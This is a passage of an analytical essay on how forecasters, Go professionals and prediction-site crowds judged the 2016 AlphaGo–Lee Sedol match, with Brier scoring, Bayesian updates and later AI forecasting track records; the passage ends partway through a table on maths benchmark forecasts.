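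The other question, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, was about Lee's chances after he had lost the first two games. In total, 73 people gave him a combined 25 percent chance of winning at least one, and he won the fourth. If his chance was the same in every game, that works out to about 9 percent per game. The 98 percent forecast on Good Judgment Open left him a 2 percent chance of winning three in a row, or about 27 percent per game. But few people distinguish carefully between 98 percent and 99.9, so the two groups may have disagreed less than these figures suggest.

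### The Go players' poll

Uberdude, a British amateur 4 dan, started a poll in late January on Life in 19x19, an English-language Go forum. Voters chose a final score. The thread, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, now shows 113 votes:

| Result | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lee wins 5–0 | 29 | 26% |
| Lee wins 4–1 | 35 | 31% |
| Lee wins 3–2 | 16 | 14% |
| Too close to call | 10 | 9% |
| AlphaGo wins 3–2 | 5 | 4% |
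| AlphaGo wins 4–1 | 12 | 11% |
| AlphaGo wins 5–0 | 6 | 5% |

Lee received 71 percent of the votes and AlphaGo 20 percent, including 11 percent for the actual score of 4–1. But the poll stayed open after the match, and some of these votes were late. Just after the first game, Uberdude counted only 17 votes for AlphaGo, six fewer than the table shows. On 15 March, Uberdude congratulated the seven people who had picked 4–1, so five of the twelve votes for that score came in after the match. One of the votes for a 5–0 Lee win was also late. Without the six late votes for AlphaGo and the one for Lee, AlphaGo's share was about 16 percent.

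A vote for a score implies a rough chance of winning the match, assuming that AlphaGo has the same chance in every game and that each voter picks the most likely score. Under those assumptions, a voter would pick 5–0 to Lee if AlphaGo's chance in each game were below one in six, and 4–1 to Lee if it were between one in six and one in three. AlphaGo's chance of winning the match would be 4 percent at the first limit and 21 percent at the second. The median voter on the Go forum chose 4–1 to Lee, which implies that AlphaGo had roughly a 4 to 21 percent chance of winning the match, far below the 65 percent on Good Judgment Open.

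The forum's voters still gave AlphaGo more credit than the top professionals did. On 6 March the forum user Kirby summarised in the same thread a Korean article in which Park Junghwan, Ke Jie and Iyama Yuta, the leading players of Korea, China and Japan, all expected Lee to win 5–0. Only about a quarter of the forum's voters predicted that score. Kirby's second-hand summary is the only pre-match record of a forecast by Iyama.

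The conversion fails for anyone who thought AlphaGo's strength was very uncertain. A user called CutFirstThinkLater gave the two sides nearly equal chances, with Lee slightly ahead, and thought the most likely score was 4–1 to Lee, followed by 5–0 to AlphaGo. A poll that allowed one answer per person had to count this as a confident vote for Lee. The user argued that top professionals are close in strength because they are all near a human limit, but that a program's strength need not level off near the same point. AlphaGo would therefore probably be clearly weaker or clearly stronger than Lee, and the match would be one-sided either way.

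John Tilley, who joined the forum on 1 March, predicted that Lee would win 4–1, basing his argument on the careers of human players. Cho Chikun, one of the great Japanese champions, had needed six years of training to become a professional 1 dan and about twelve more to start winning the biggest titles. Tilley thought AlphaGo had done the easy part. CutFirstThinkLater answered that humans improve more slowly near the top because they are reaching the limits of their brains, and that a machine's limits are different. Tilley's figures show how large the gap between Fan and Lee was, but they are very little help in estimating how long a program would take to close it.

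Two of the few who voted for AlphaGo explained their reasons after the first game. One voted for 3–2, remembering how suffocating it felt to play a program online and know that it was unlikely to make a mistake late in the game. The other predicted 5–0, expecting Lee to keep underestimating AlphaGo.

### Betting odds

The betting evidence is limited. GeekWire reported in mid-February that the odds on BitBet, a site that took bets in bitcoin, favoured Lee, but it updated the report the next day because the odds had shifted. Shortly before the match, a Life in 19x19 user found BitBet offering even odds, which imply a chance of about 50 percent. Another user warned that the site had poor reviews and seemed to have suspended payouts.

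Doubts about payment don't favour either side, but they deter people who would otherwise bet against odds they thought were wrong. Many Go players should have found even money on Lee very attractive. Uberdude offered to bet other forum members £10 at evens that Lee would win, with payment by PayPal or bank transfer. CutFirstThinkLater looked at BitBet and concluded that many people there knew nothing about Go and were trusting Google.

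### A superforecaster at 5 percent

In early February a superforecaster posting as Jean-Pierre defended a forecast on Good Judgment Open that began at 10 percent and soon fell to 5. Jean-Pierre was forecasting about 50 questions at the time, and this was one of the five he or she felt most confident about.

Jean-Pierre argued from the gap in rank between Fan and Lee that AlphaGo must have been far weaker than Lee in October. Fan would be lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee, yet he had won two of his ten games against AlphaGo, and Jean-Pierre thought Fan had underperformed. He also argued that five months was too short for AlphaGo to catch up, citing Kim's list of its weaknesses, Kim's warning that self-play would stop producing gains, and the nine years chess programs had taken to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov.

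Other users suggested that Fan might have been experimenting. One had watched four poker professionals play the program Claudico in 2015 and thought that only two of them had been trying to win. If Fan had treated his games the same way, the October results made AlphaGo look stronger than it was. But the user also worried that Lee might not take his match seriously either.

Jean-Pierre also gave Lee a 65 to 75 percent chance of winning 5–0. If Lee's chance of winning were the same in every game, AlphaGo would have about a 6 to 8 percent chance of winning each game and at most a 0.5 percent chance of winning the match. The forecast of 5 percent was ten times higher, so most of it must have come from the possibility that AlphaGo had become much stronger. Jean-Pierre confirmed this later in the exchange, saying the figure would have been closer to 1 percent if AlphaGo had not improved since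 October. The forecast therefore gave a large improvement only a few percent chance.

Another user moved to 20 percent after reading the analyses by Kim and Diamond. This user's only remaining doubt was whether AlphaGo could learn to avoid those weaknesses before the match, and the game analyses could not reduce that uncertainty.

### The challenge as evidence

Another user, who had also watched Kim's commentary, asked Jean-Pierre to consider DeepMind's behaviour. If AlphaGo had only a 5 percent chance, the user asked, why would the company hold the match in March rather than wait until April or May, when the program would be stronger? The user also asked whether DeepMind would offer a $1 million prize if it expected to lose. The user argued that even someone who had put AlphaGo's chance at 5 percent in October should raise it considerably on seeing the challenge, and asked what reasons there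 were for staying below 25 percent.

Jean-Pierre did not want to "read too much into the DeepMind team's actions". That is a reason for caution, but not for ignoring them altogether. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how much they should have counted. It is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if AlphaGo is going to win ÷ how likely it is if AlphaGo is going to lose).

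A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. If DeepMind was five times as likely to issue this challenge, with this date and prize, when its program was going to win as when it was going to lose, the odds become 5 to 19, and the probability is 5/(5 + 19), or about 21 percent. Reaching 25 percent would require a ratio of a little over six. Reaching 65 percent would require a ratio of about 35, and a press announcement is not such strong evidence.

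The prize alone does not support the figure of five. A company with a 5 percent chance of winning expects to pay out $950,000, and one with a 95 percent chance expects to pay $50,000, but the difference is tiny for Google. A Life in 19x19 user had argued in January that the project's funders had no intention of giving Lee a million dollars. Uberdude called the sum "pocket change" and later pointed out that Google had just overtaken Apple as the world's most valuable company, so even a small rise in its share price would repay the money many times over.

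The date of the match is better evidence that DeepMind expected to win. AlphaGo was improving every few weeks, and DeepMind could have postponed the match by a couple of months with little downside unless it feared that Facebook would beat a top professional first. But a company may reasonably play a match it expects to lose. A single win against Lee would have been a milestone, the publicity was valuable whatever the result, and IBM had lost its first match against Kasparov without much harm.

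The challenge was evidence only of what DeepMind believed, and DeepMind had no recent test of AlphaGo against a top human. If Hassabis sincerely put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 50 percent, an outsider who knew what he believed would have ended up near 50 percent too.

About a week after the exchange, Hassabis made his remark about internal tests. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, also reported the remark and attributed the 5 percent estimate to the Korean press. If a company about to win was three times as likely to make that remark as one about to lose, the odds of an AlphaGo win rise from 5 to 19 to 15 to 19, or about 44 percent. Multiplying the odds this way is strictly correct only if the remark adds new evidence, but the same test results may have prompted both the challenge and the remark. An estimate between 21 and 44 percent would have been easier to defend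 than 5 percent.

### How the forecasts scored

Good Judgment Open grades forecasts with the Brier score, a penalty based on squared errors. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome for "yes", squares it, does the same for "no", and adds the two. The result runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. A 5 percent forecast for AlphaGo was off by 0.95 on each side, so its penalty is 0.95² + 0.95², or about 1.81. (Some publications count only one side, which halves every score.)

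| Forecast for AlphaGo | Who gave it | Penalty after AlphaGo won | Penalty if Lee had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Jean-Pierre | 1.81 | 0.01 |
| 8% | A second superforecaster | 1.69 | 0.01 |
| 20% | The user who had read Kim and Diamond | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| 50% | Hassabis | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 65% | Good Judgment Open crowd, reportedly | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The penalty grows faster as the error grows. A forecast of 50 percent received twice the penalty of a 65 percent forecast, and a forecast of 5 percent received more than seven times the penalty of the 65 percent forecast.

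The site scores forecasters by their average penalty over the days a question was open, and a relative score compares that average with the typical forecaster's. The best relative score on the AlphaGo question was about −0.34. Since the lowest possible penalty is zero, the typical forecaster's average penalty must have been at least 0.34, which is what a constant forecast of 59 percent would receive. This agrees better with GeekWire's "little more than 50-50" than with a steady 65 percent. Both figures could be right because the consensus on the site's chart gives weight to recent forecasts, while the relative score compares all forecasters.

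Brier scoring is meant to reward honesty. A person who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects the lowest penalty from saying 40 percent. But someone who wants to finish at the top of a leaderboard may do better by taking an extreme position and hoping to be right. A user called WJK asked the second superforecaster, who had given AlphaGo an 8 percent chance, whether they would bet on Lee at 3:2, winning $2 if Lee won and losing $3 if AlphaGo did. At 8 percent, that bet has an expected profit of $1.60. The superforecaster called it a "no-brainer" but declined, then explained that Good Judgment was technically a game and that part of the 8 percent was "playing the game". Their true estimate was presumably higher, but they did not state it in the exchange.

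### Did superforecasters say 20 percent?

The forecasts became the subject of an argument years later, after Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed whether AI improves gradually or in sudden jumps. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump, and attributed the fast progress to low previous investment in Go programs. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee. He said he had bet with them and changed his mind only after the result.

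A reader checked and posted the two sites' figures, 65 and 64 percent. The reader proposed marking Yudkowsky's statement as false, and said that if the superforecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust them a little more and him a little less. The correction mattered because Yudkowsky was using AlphaGo as an example of progress that had surprised good forecasters.

Yudkowsky replied that neither site was restricted to superforecasters, and that he remembered the superforecasters in particular being at around 20 percent. He linked to one example on Good Judgment Open. He said his memory was not generally great, but he would be surprised to be wrong about this because he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same. The reader accepted that he might have meant a smaller group.

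Other readers wondered whether he was thinking of the earlier Metaculus question about any professional, where the forecast had been low before the news about Fan. One argued that a rise from about 20 to 90 percent supported his point anyway, since it showed that the breakthrough had surprised people. The objection was that the question covered only 2016, so a forecaster could think a breakthrough was near and still doubt that it would come that year.

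Two superforecasters on Good Judgment Open were well below 20 percent, which gives Yudkowsky some support. But they are not a fair sample, because WJK had questioned them for being so far from the people at 60 percent or more. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* stresses that its superforecasts come from a team process that combines many people's judgements. Two individual forecasts are no substitute for that, and nobody in the dispute produced a combined figure for superforecasters alone. Yudkowsky's recollection may be accurate for the people he was reading, but it is wrong about the public forecasts, which had AlphaGo as a modest favourite.

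The larger surprise on these sites came in January, when Metaculus users learned that AlphaGo had beaten Fan and changed their forecasts by 60 percentage points. Most of them then thought the program was more likely than not to beat Lee as well.

### Why the mixed crowds did better than the Go players

Go players could judge from the October games that AlphaGo was then weaker than Lee. People who could not read the games had to rely on other evidence, such as Google's resources, the speed of AlphaGo's progress and DeepMind's decision to challenge Lee. This evidence happened to be a better guide to the March version. CutFirstThinkLater made a similar criticism before the match, saying that the professionals relied on the October games and their experience of older programs, and showed little understanding of how AlphaGo worked.

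The mixed crowds also had some of the Go players' knowledge, because users posted links to Kim's commentary and argued about it. Combining forecasts lets people with different information correct one another. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, superforecasters in the project's tournaments did considerably better than the project's own prediction market, and the project beat a market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 or 30 percent. On AlphaGo, however, the two superforecasters who argued their case in detail did much worse than the ordinary crowd around them.

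A less flattering explanation is that many people simply trusted Google. Someone who believes that a giant technology company always wins would be right about AlphaGo but wrong about many other projects. A correct answer to a single question doesn't show whether a person reasoned this way or thought carefully about training methods.

One match is also very little evidence about who forecasts well. All 571 people on Good Judgment Open were predicting the same event, and its outcome depended almost entirely on one unknown, how much AlphaGo had improved. They would be right or wrong together, so their number does not make the result more convincing. AlphaGo's win was about four times as likely if the crowd's 65 percent was the correct probability as it would have been at 15 percent, which is within the range implied by the Go players' poll. This favours the crowd, but a lucky guess could easily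 do as well. Hassabis knew far more than any of these forecasters, yet his 50 percent forecast received twice the crowd's penalty.

Metaculus users' record on the related questions is also mixed. They estimated a 30 percent chance that a program would beat a professional in 2016, and one did. They gave Lee a 25 percent chance of winning at least one of the last three games, and he won game 4.

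## Why the confident forecasts failed

Almost every forecast of the match depended on a guess about how much AlphaGo would improve between October and March. Over the next year and a half, DeepMind released some information about how much it had improved, so we can now check those guesses and ask why so many people were so confident in them.

### What DeepMind changed

After the match, DeepMind said it had improved AlphaGo's value network, policy network and search, and had used faster chips. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., October 2017) gave the details when it introduced AlphaGo Zero and compared it with the earlier versions.

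The most important change was probably in how DeepMind trained the value network. In the October version, the network learned from games that the policy network played against itself without search, at roughly the level of a 3-dan amateur, so it learned who tends to win a position when two such players finish the game. For the March version, DeepMind trained it on fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself. Because the play was stronger, the results were a better guide to who had been ahead. DeepMind repeated the process several times, and each round produced a stronger program whose games were better training material for the next round.

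Both networks were also larger and trained for longer. During play, the March version evaluated positions faster because it ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips Google had designed for neural networks, instead of the October version's 176 graphics processors.

DeepMind has not said how much each change contributed. The chips probably mattered least, because extra graphics processors had added little to the October version. Andy Okun wrote in a report on David Silver's May 2017 talk in Wuzhen, China, that the later version, Master, was three stones stronger than the March version and used a tenth of the computation.

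Forecasters could not have known most of this. The *Nature* paper described the older way of training the value network. A careful reader could have worked out that DeepMind could retrain AlphaGo, but not that each version was now producing better training data for the next.

### How large was the gain?

The March version of AlphaGo won more than half its games against the October version while giving it a handicap of three to four stones. DeepMind first rated the March version at about 4,500, some 1,000 points above Lee, but warned that this figure came from self-play.

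There were good reasons for the warning. In an online question session in October 2017, which a poster copied into the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released*, Silver said that training by self-play made AlphaGo "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself". If the October version misjudged a certain kind of fight, a successor that learned from many such fights could beat it that way repeatedly, and its rating would rise with every win. The successor would gain nothing against a person who judged the fight correctly. In June 2016, when players heard a rumour of another four-stone gain, wineandgolover suggested in *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?* that the newest version might simply have learned to exploit the weakness Lee had found in game 4.

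A version of AlphaGo that starts with three extra stones is far ahead, so it gives up points to make its win safer, and a stronger opponent can take those points until the lead is gone. According to Okun, professionals in Wuzhen thought this might be why handicaps between versions didn't convert directly into handicaps against people. They had just watched AlphaGo give up points against Ke Jie and win by half a point. Silver also said in the question session that DeepMind had not trained the networks for handicap play.

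Earlier results suggest how large the distortion might be. The October version could give Zen or Crazy Stone four stones, and similar programs had beaten 9-dan professionals in exhibition games with three to five stones. Taken at face value, these results make the October version about as strong as a 9 dan. Its games against Fan put it one and a half to two stones lower, so up to two of the four stones may not have carried over to games against people. If the gain between October and March shrinks in the same proportion, it comes to between one and a half and two and a half stones. This estimate is rough because the exhibition games were few and involved older programs.

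DeepMind included the results of the matches against Fan and Lee in the 2017 ratings because, Silver and colleagues wrote, AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high". The March version's rating fell to 3,739. That was still 595 points above the October version's 3,144, a gain that would have taken more than two and a half years at the old pace of one amateur dan a year.

With Lee at about 3,500, the new rating implies that AlphaGo had an 80 percent chance of winning each game and a 94 percent chance of winning the match. This reasoning is partly circular, because the 80 percent figure is little more than the match result in another form. A 4–1 score alone implies a gap of 241 points, which would put AlphaGo at 3,741, almost exactly the published figure. Five games are also a small sample, and the result is compatible with a chance per game of anywhere from about 28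 to 99 percent.

Considering a range of gains is safer. The table starts from the October version's rating of 3,144 and counts each stone as 230 points, DeepMind's figure for one amateur dan.

| Gain since October | AlphaGo's chance in each game | AlphaGo's chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1% |
| 1 stone | 33% | 20% |
| 1.5 stones | 48% | 47% |
| 2 stones | 65% | 76% |
| 595 points (the 2017 ratings) | 80% | 94% |
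| 3 stones | 87% | 98% |

At one and a half stones, the low end of the range, the match would still have been about even. AlphaGo may have had less than a 94 percent chance of winning, but it was very unlikely to have been the hopeless underdog that most professionals expected.

### Did forecasters ignore the improvement?

Many of the professionals studied the October games closely and then predicted the March result as if Lee would face the same program. There were public signs from the first day that he would not. When Huang announced the win over Fan to the programmers' mailing list, he apologised in advance for slow replies because he was "very busy preparing AlphaGo for the match".

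The conditional forecasts help show how much this mistake explains, because they separate a player's opinion of the October version of AlphaGo from his opinion of its progress since then. Yoo and Shi saw the same gap between that version and Lee as their colleagues did, but were less confident that Lee would win because they allowed for progress.

Some of the most confident forecasters, including Lee, Kim and the superforecaster Jean-Pierre, had considered that AlphaGo might improve in the five months before the match, but they underestimated how much.

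### The wrong pace

Schaeffer expected AlphaGo to improve about as fast as chess programs had, and Tilley about as fast as human players do over their careers. AlphaGo could improve much faster than either because DeepMind could train a new version within weeks.

The history of Go programs also encouraged low expectations. In *Learning to Play* (2026), Aske Plaat, a computer scientist who has written game-playing programs, recalls that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years. Researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, he writes, and many stubborn master's students had tried them and confirmed this. After AlphaGo's third win, ChessBase explained that Lee's prediction of a 4–1 win at worst had even seemed generous to AlphaGo, because a refined version of the Go program Crazy Stone running on the world's most powerful supercomputer would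 still not have worried a world-class player.

By February, however, this argument was weak. AlphaGo's win over Fan showed that the long stagnation was over. Whatever had ended it could easily produce further gains, and forecasters had no particular reason to think AlphaGo had stopped improving the month it played Fan.

Still, it would be unfair to say anyone should have predicted a gain of 595 points. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's contributors, told the University of Toronto that "no one expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did". He was describing the shock at the press conference after game 1, so he may have meant the Go world more than his own team. AlphaGo also did not keep improving at the same rate. In June 2016, a slide from a Google talk described the newest version as stronger than the one that had played Lee, "but definitely not four stones", according to a post in wineandgolover's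 thread. A low estimate of the gain was reasonable, but near certainty about it was much harder to justify.

Lee was also probably too sure of winning, even if he judged the gap between himself and AlphaGo correctly. In early March he put the current program about half a stone below him and said he would almost never lose to a player that much weaker. Half a stone is about 115 points on DeepMind's scale, which would give AlphaGo a 34 percent chance in each game and a 22 percent chance of winning the match. A stone may be worth more between professionals than between amateurs, but probably not so much more that half a stone makes the result nearly certain. Fan and Lee were almost 600 points apart. If that was at most three stones, the traditional estimate of the range among professionals, a stone was worth at least 200 points. In 2024, Lee wrote that he had underestimated how powerful AI could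 be.

### Did professionals misread the October version?

AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not its margin, so a narrow win over Fan could hide a large difference in strength. The experts may therefore have underestimated AlphaGo even before it improved.

The style of the games would have encouraged the confident forecasts. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* describes the October version's play as comfortably recognisable, with familiar openings and solid defensive shapes. Nothing in that play suggested that the world's best players could not beat the program.

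Evidence other than the winning margins indicates that the October version was weaker than Lee. It lost two of its ten games to Fan and got into serious trouble in others. According to Go Magic, analysis with far stronger modern programs also shows that some of its conservative moves were inefficient. To equal Lee, it would have needed a rating about 360 points higher than DeepMind gave it, which is outside even the wide range that its games against Fan allow. (The 2017 rating of 3,144 is not an independent check, because DeepMind carried it over from the earlier tests.) Yoo and the other professionals who made similar judgements were probably right that Lee would have beaten the October version easily. Their mistake was to judge the version that played Lee by the strength of the October one.

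Misreading AlphaGo's style may have hurt Lee more during the match than it hurt the forecasters before it. *Renewal*, Fan, Gu and Zhou's commentary on game 5, describes how AlphaGo made an exchange early in the fighting that killed a group of its own stones. It looked like another critical blunder, and Lee was visibly encouraged, but AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances barely moved. The dead stones made a sequence work at the bottom of the board that would have failed earlier, and AlphaGo took a large profit there. Its estimate was soon above 70 percent.

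A few moves later, Lee cautiously secured a group instead of running out into the centre. Fan thought Lee would have run out about nine times in ten, and that he held back mainly because he felt he was ahead. AlphaGo's estimate of its own winning chances rose to 76 percent, then to 84 percent by move 90. AlphaGo had badly misjudged its chances in game 4, so these figures do not prove that losing the stones was harmless. But Fan's account suggests that even in the fifth game, one of the world's best players had trouble telling how well the program was doing.

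### Trust in DeepMind

A forecaster who believed Hassabis's mid-February hints should have raised their estimate of AlphaGo's chances. Ke, Chou and Kim had already given their forecasts by then, but Lee repeated his confident prediction on 22 February and again in March.

Even DeepMind couldn't tell how much of the new version's advantage over the old one would carry over to a match against Lee, and Hassabis publicly put AlphaGo's chance of winning at only around 50 percent. Forecasters who gave it a 5 percent chance could have corrected most of their error by listening to DeepMind, but that would not have led them to 94 percent.

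### Pride and loyalty

Go professionals may well have hoped Lee would win and let that influence their forecasts. They had spent their lives on a game that many people thought still depended on human intuition, and Lee was a national hero in South Korea. Some players dismissed Fan's defeat by questioning his strength or suggesting that years in Europe had weakened his play, according to Go Magic. Others sympathised with him over the psychological burden of repeated losses to a machine.

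The first of these points was fair. Fan was much weaker than Lee, and anyone estimating AlphaGo's strength had to take that into account. But the forecasters were wrong to treat a good reason for discounting the October result as a reason for discounting the program in March.

Loyalty to Lee also doesn't explain who was most confident. Koreans, including Yang, Kang and Hajin Lee, made some of the more cautious forecasts, while Chou, who is from Taiwan, and Ke, a Chinese rival who had just beaten Lee, made two of the most confident. Many people with no professional pride at stake made the same mistake, including Baudis, Jean-Pierre and most voters on an English-language forum.

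Pride in human superiority doesn't explain the forecasts much better. A player who could not bear the idea of a computer winning would presumably have predicted that it was decades away, but Lee thought it might happen in a year or two, and Chou by 2017. Many top players were eager to play AlphaGo themselves, according to the blog post *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016). That could reflect pride, but players who had looked at the games and thought they would win would also have been eager. Pride may have made some professionals less willing to question their conclusion, but there is no good evidence that it led them to it.

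### Could Lee have been unlucky?

An unlikely result doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. Someone who gives AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of winning should expect it to win one in five such matches.

The more confident a forecast of a Lee victory was, the more bad luck is needed to explain the result. If AlphaGo had an 11 percent chance in each game, as the October ratings imply, it would win at least four games out of five only about once in 1,300 matches. At 33 percent per game, which corresponds to a gain of one stone, the chance of winning at least four is about 4 percent, and for two equal players it is 19 percent. Lee may therefore have been as good as AlphaGo, or even slightly better, and had a bad week, but it is not credible that he was as far ahead as a forecast of 5–0 assumed.

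The games offer some evidence of moderately bad luck. After the fifth game, Hassabis called it "incredibly close and tense", according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. But AlphaGo had already won the match by then, and a Lee win would only have made the score 3–2. For bad luck to explain why the forecasts of a Lee victory failed, it would have to explain his losses in the first three games, and Lee felt that he had never been ahead in the second.

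Lee may also have played below his usual level. He often used unorthodox early moves to confuse his opponents, but AlphaGo answered them well in the first game and put him on the defensive, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. A more cautious opening might have served him better. Luck does not entirely explain his play, since he had only the October games to prepare with and expected a weaker opponent. His confidence that he would win may therefore have made him more likely to lose.

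### How confident could a forecaster reasonably be?

Consider a forecaster in February with two scenarios in mind. In one, AlphaGo has gained little since October and has a 1 percent chance of winning the match. In the other, it has made the gain that in fact occurred and has a 94 percent chance. If the forecaster considers the two equally likely, AlphaGo's overall chance is

(0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 94%) = 47.5%,

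or about 48 percent. This person may agree with every criticism that Kim and An made of the October games and should still regard the match as nearly a coin toss.

The second scenario uses a number that nobody had in February, but the answer doesn't depend much on it. A forecaster who considered gains of zero, one, two and three stones equally likely would get 49 percent from the figures in the table.

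Equal weights may overstate AlphaGo's chances. If it had improved at the old pace of Go programs, it would have gained less than half a stone in five months, and a forecaster could reasonably have thought a much larger gain unlikely. But to arrive at 5 percent, the forecaster would have had to give the large gain a probability of only about 4 percent.

Anyone confident that Lee would win therefore had to be confident that AlphaGo had improved only slightly since October. That was a strong assumption, because the program's developers were still working on it, had a great deal of computing power and had just surprised even themselves by beating Fan. The October games could not support this assumption, however well someone understood them. People defended it by pointing to how quickly human players and chess programs had improved. Those comparisons had some value, but the cases were too different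 from AlphaGo to justify odds of more than twenty to one.

Forecasters who had been this confident should have changed their minds quickly once the match began. AlphaGo was about seven times as likely to win a game if it had made the large gain as if it had made none. Someone who gave the large gain a 4 percent probability before the match should have raised that to about 24 percent after game 1 and about 69 percent after game 2. Someone who started at 50 percent would have been at 88 percent after game 1. Michael Redmond's reaction on the English broadcast at the end of that game was closer to what would be expected from someone who started at 50 percent. "It's happened once, it's probably going to happen again now," he said, according to the Future of Life Institute.

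## Whether later forecasts of AI repeated the error

Ke Jie changed his mind after the first game too. He had expected a 5–0 win for Lee, and the next day he admitted to the Shanghai Daily that he had underestimated AlphaGo. He still thought he would beat it himself. Shine ran the interview under a headline saying that AlphaGo couldn't beat him, although he put his chances at only 60 percent. (Park, of the Korean paper Aju Business Daily, repeated the remarks after AlphaGo's second win, which made Ke look more stubborn than he was.)

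Ke's estimate of 60 percent was sensible for the version playing in Seoul. He had won eight of his ten games against Lee, and AlphaGo went on to win four of its five, so both had an 80 percent record against him. But any match against Ke would involve a later version. Ke seems to have realised this, because he added that AlphaGo might overtake every human player within years, or "even a few months later". He lost to AlphaGo in May 2017, when it was about three stones stronger than the version that had played Lee.

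Judging by AlphaGo's games against Fan, Lee thought in early March 2016 that he could give it a two-stone handicap and win. By April 2017 he thought he could beat it if he received two stones. pookpooi (2017), in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, relayed the later remark on the Life in 19x19 forum, where users were voting on AlphaGo's coming matches against Ke and a team of Chinese professionals. Of 53 voters, 46 (87 percent) expected AlphaGo to win both, and it did. In the forum's 2016 poll, a fifth of voters had picked AlphaGo to beat Lee.

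But the 2017 question was much easier. Master had won its 60 fast games in January, so the voters had recently seen AlphaGo beat most of the best players in the world. It would have been a heavy favourite even if it had not improved since then, so they did not have to guess how much it had. Miles Brundage had given a 90 percent chance that no human would beat AlphaGo in 2017, and he called this forecast "a freebie in retrospect" when he scored his predictions afterwards.

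### What machine learning researchers expected in 2016

Seven weeks after the Seoul match ended, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) began the survey published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when AI would be able to reach 32 milestones, and put each milestone to a random group of at least 24 respondents. The respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years.

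Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The table shows some of them, with the median answers of the respondents who were asked for dates.

| Milestone | Years until an even chance, as forecast in 2016 | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
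| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 5 | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 5 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 5.5 | No |
| Write simple programs in Python | 10 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 10 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths contest | 35 | No |

By Levermore's estimate, the researchers' answers implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen by then, and ten did. The forecasts gave eight of them at least even odds, and four of those happened. Six of the other 24 happened earlier than forecast. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19, or 0.21 in the version Levermore (2023) posted on another page. On the one-sided scale used there, always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Moving all the dates 1.5 times later or sooner would have worsened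 the score.

At least up to early 2023, these researchers did not underestimate the pace of AI progress on average. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code but more slowly at games and robotics, and these errors cancelled out.

Some of the apparent overestimates may not be real. Survey respondents estimated when a well-funded lab could reach a milestone within a year if it chose to, but Levermore could only check whether anyone had publicly done so. A lab with DeepMind's resources might have reached the Angry Birds milestone in 2019 if it had tried. Brundage's point about Google's effort on Go applies here too.

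The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents' answers tended to imply later dates when Grace and colleagues asked how likely a milestone was within a given number of years than when they asked when it would reach a given probability. One milestone was beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as a human plays, perhaps 50,000 for Lee. Respondents asked for a date put this 8.5 years away, while the estimate combining both wordings was 17.6 years.

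### StarCraft after the first win

StarCraft 2 is a computer game in which two players build and command armies in real time without seeing most of what the other is doing. After Go, many researchers saw it as a natural next target. On Metaculus, 258 forecasters answered the question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, and their median date for a program beating a professional was 8 August 2019. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in private matches the month before.

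The crowd's forecast was about six and a half months too late, an error in the same direction as the AlphaGo forecasts. But the crowd had been fairly uncertain. It had put a 25 percent chance on a date before 29 January, and the announcement came on 24 January. A well-calibrated forecaster should be this surprised one time in four, whereas the Go professionals who gave AlphaGo no chance had left almost no room for error.

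Anyone who concluded from AlphaStar's first wins that the top StarCraft players would soon lose was wrong. AlphaGo beat Lee five months after it beat Fan. In StarCraft, no program had beaten one of the ten best players by the end of November 2023, nearly five years after AlphaStar's first wins, according to *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019). The researchers in the 2016 survey had expected AI to beat the best players by about 2022. Brundage was also too optimistic. He gave a 60 percent chance to substantial progress in StarCraft with deep learning in 2017, and later marked that forecast as false.

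### Mathematics

The clearest repeat of the 2016 mistake came from a tournament held in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts and asked them about AI, climate technology, weapons and other matters. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what then happened in AI:

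| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

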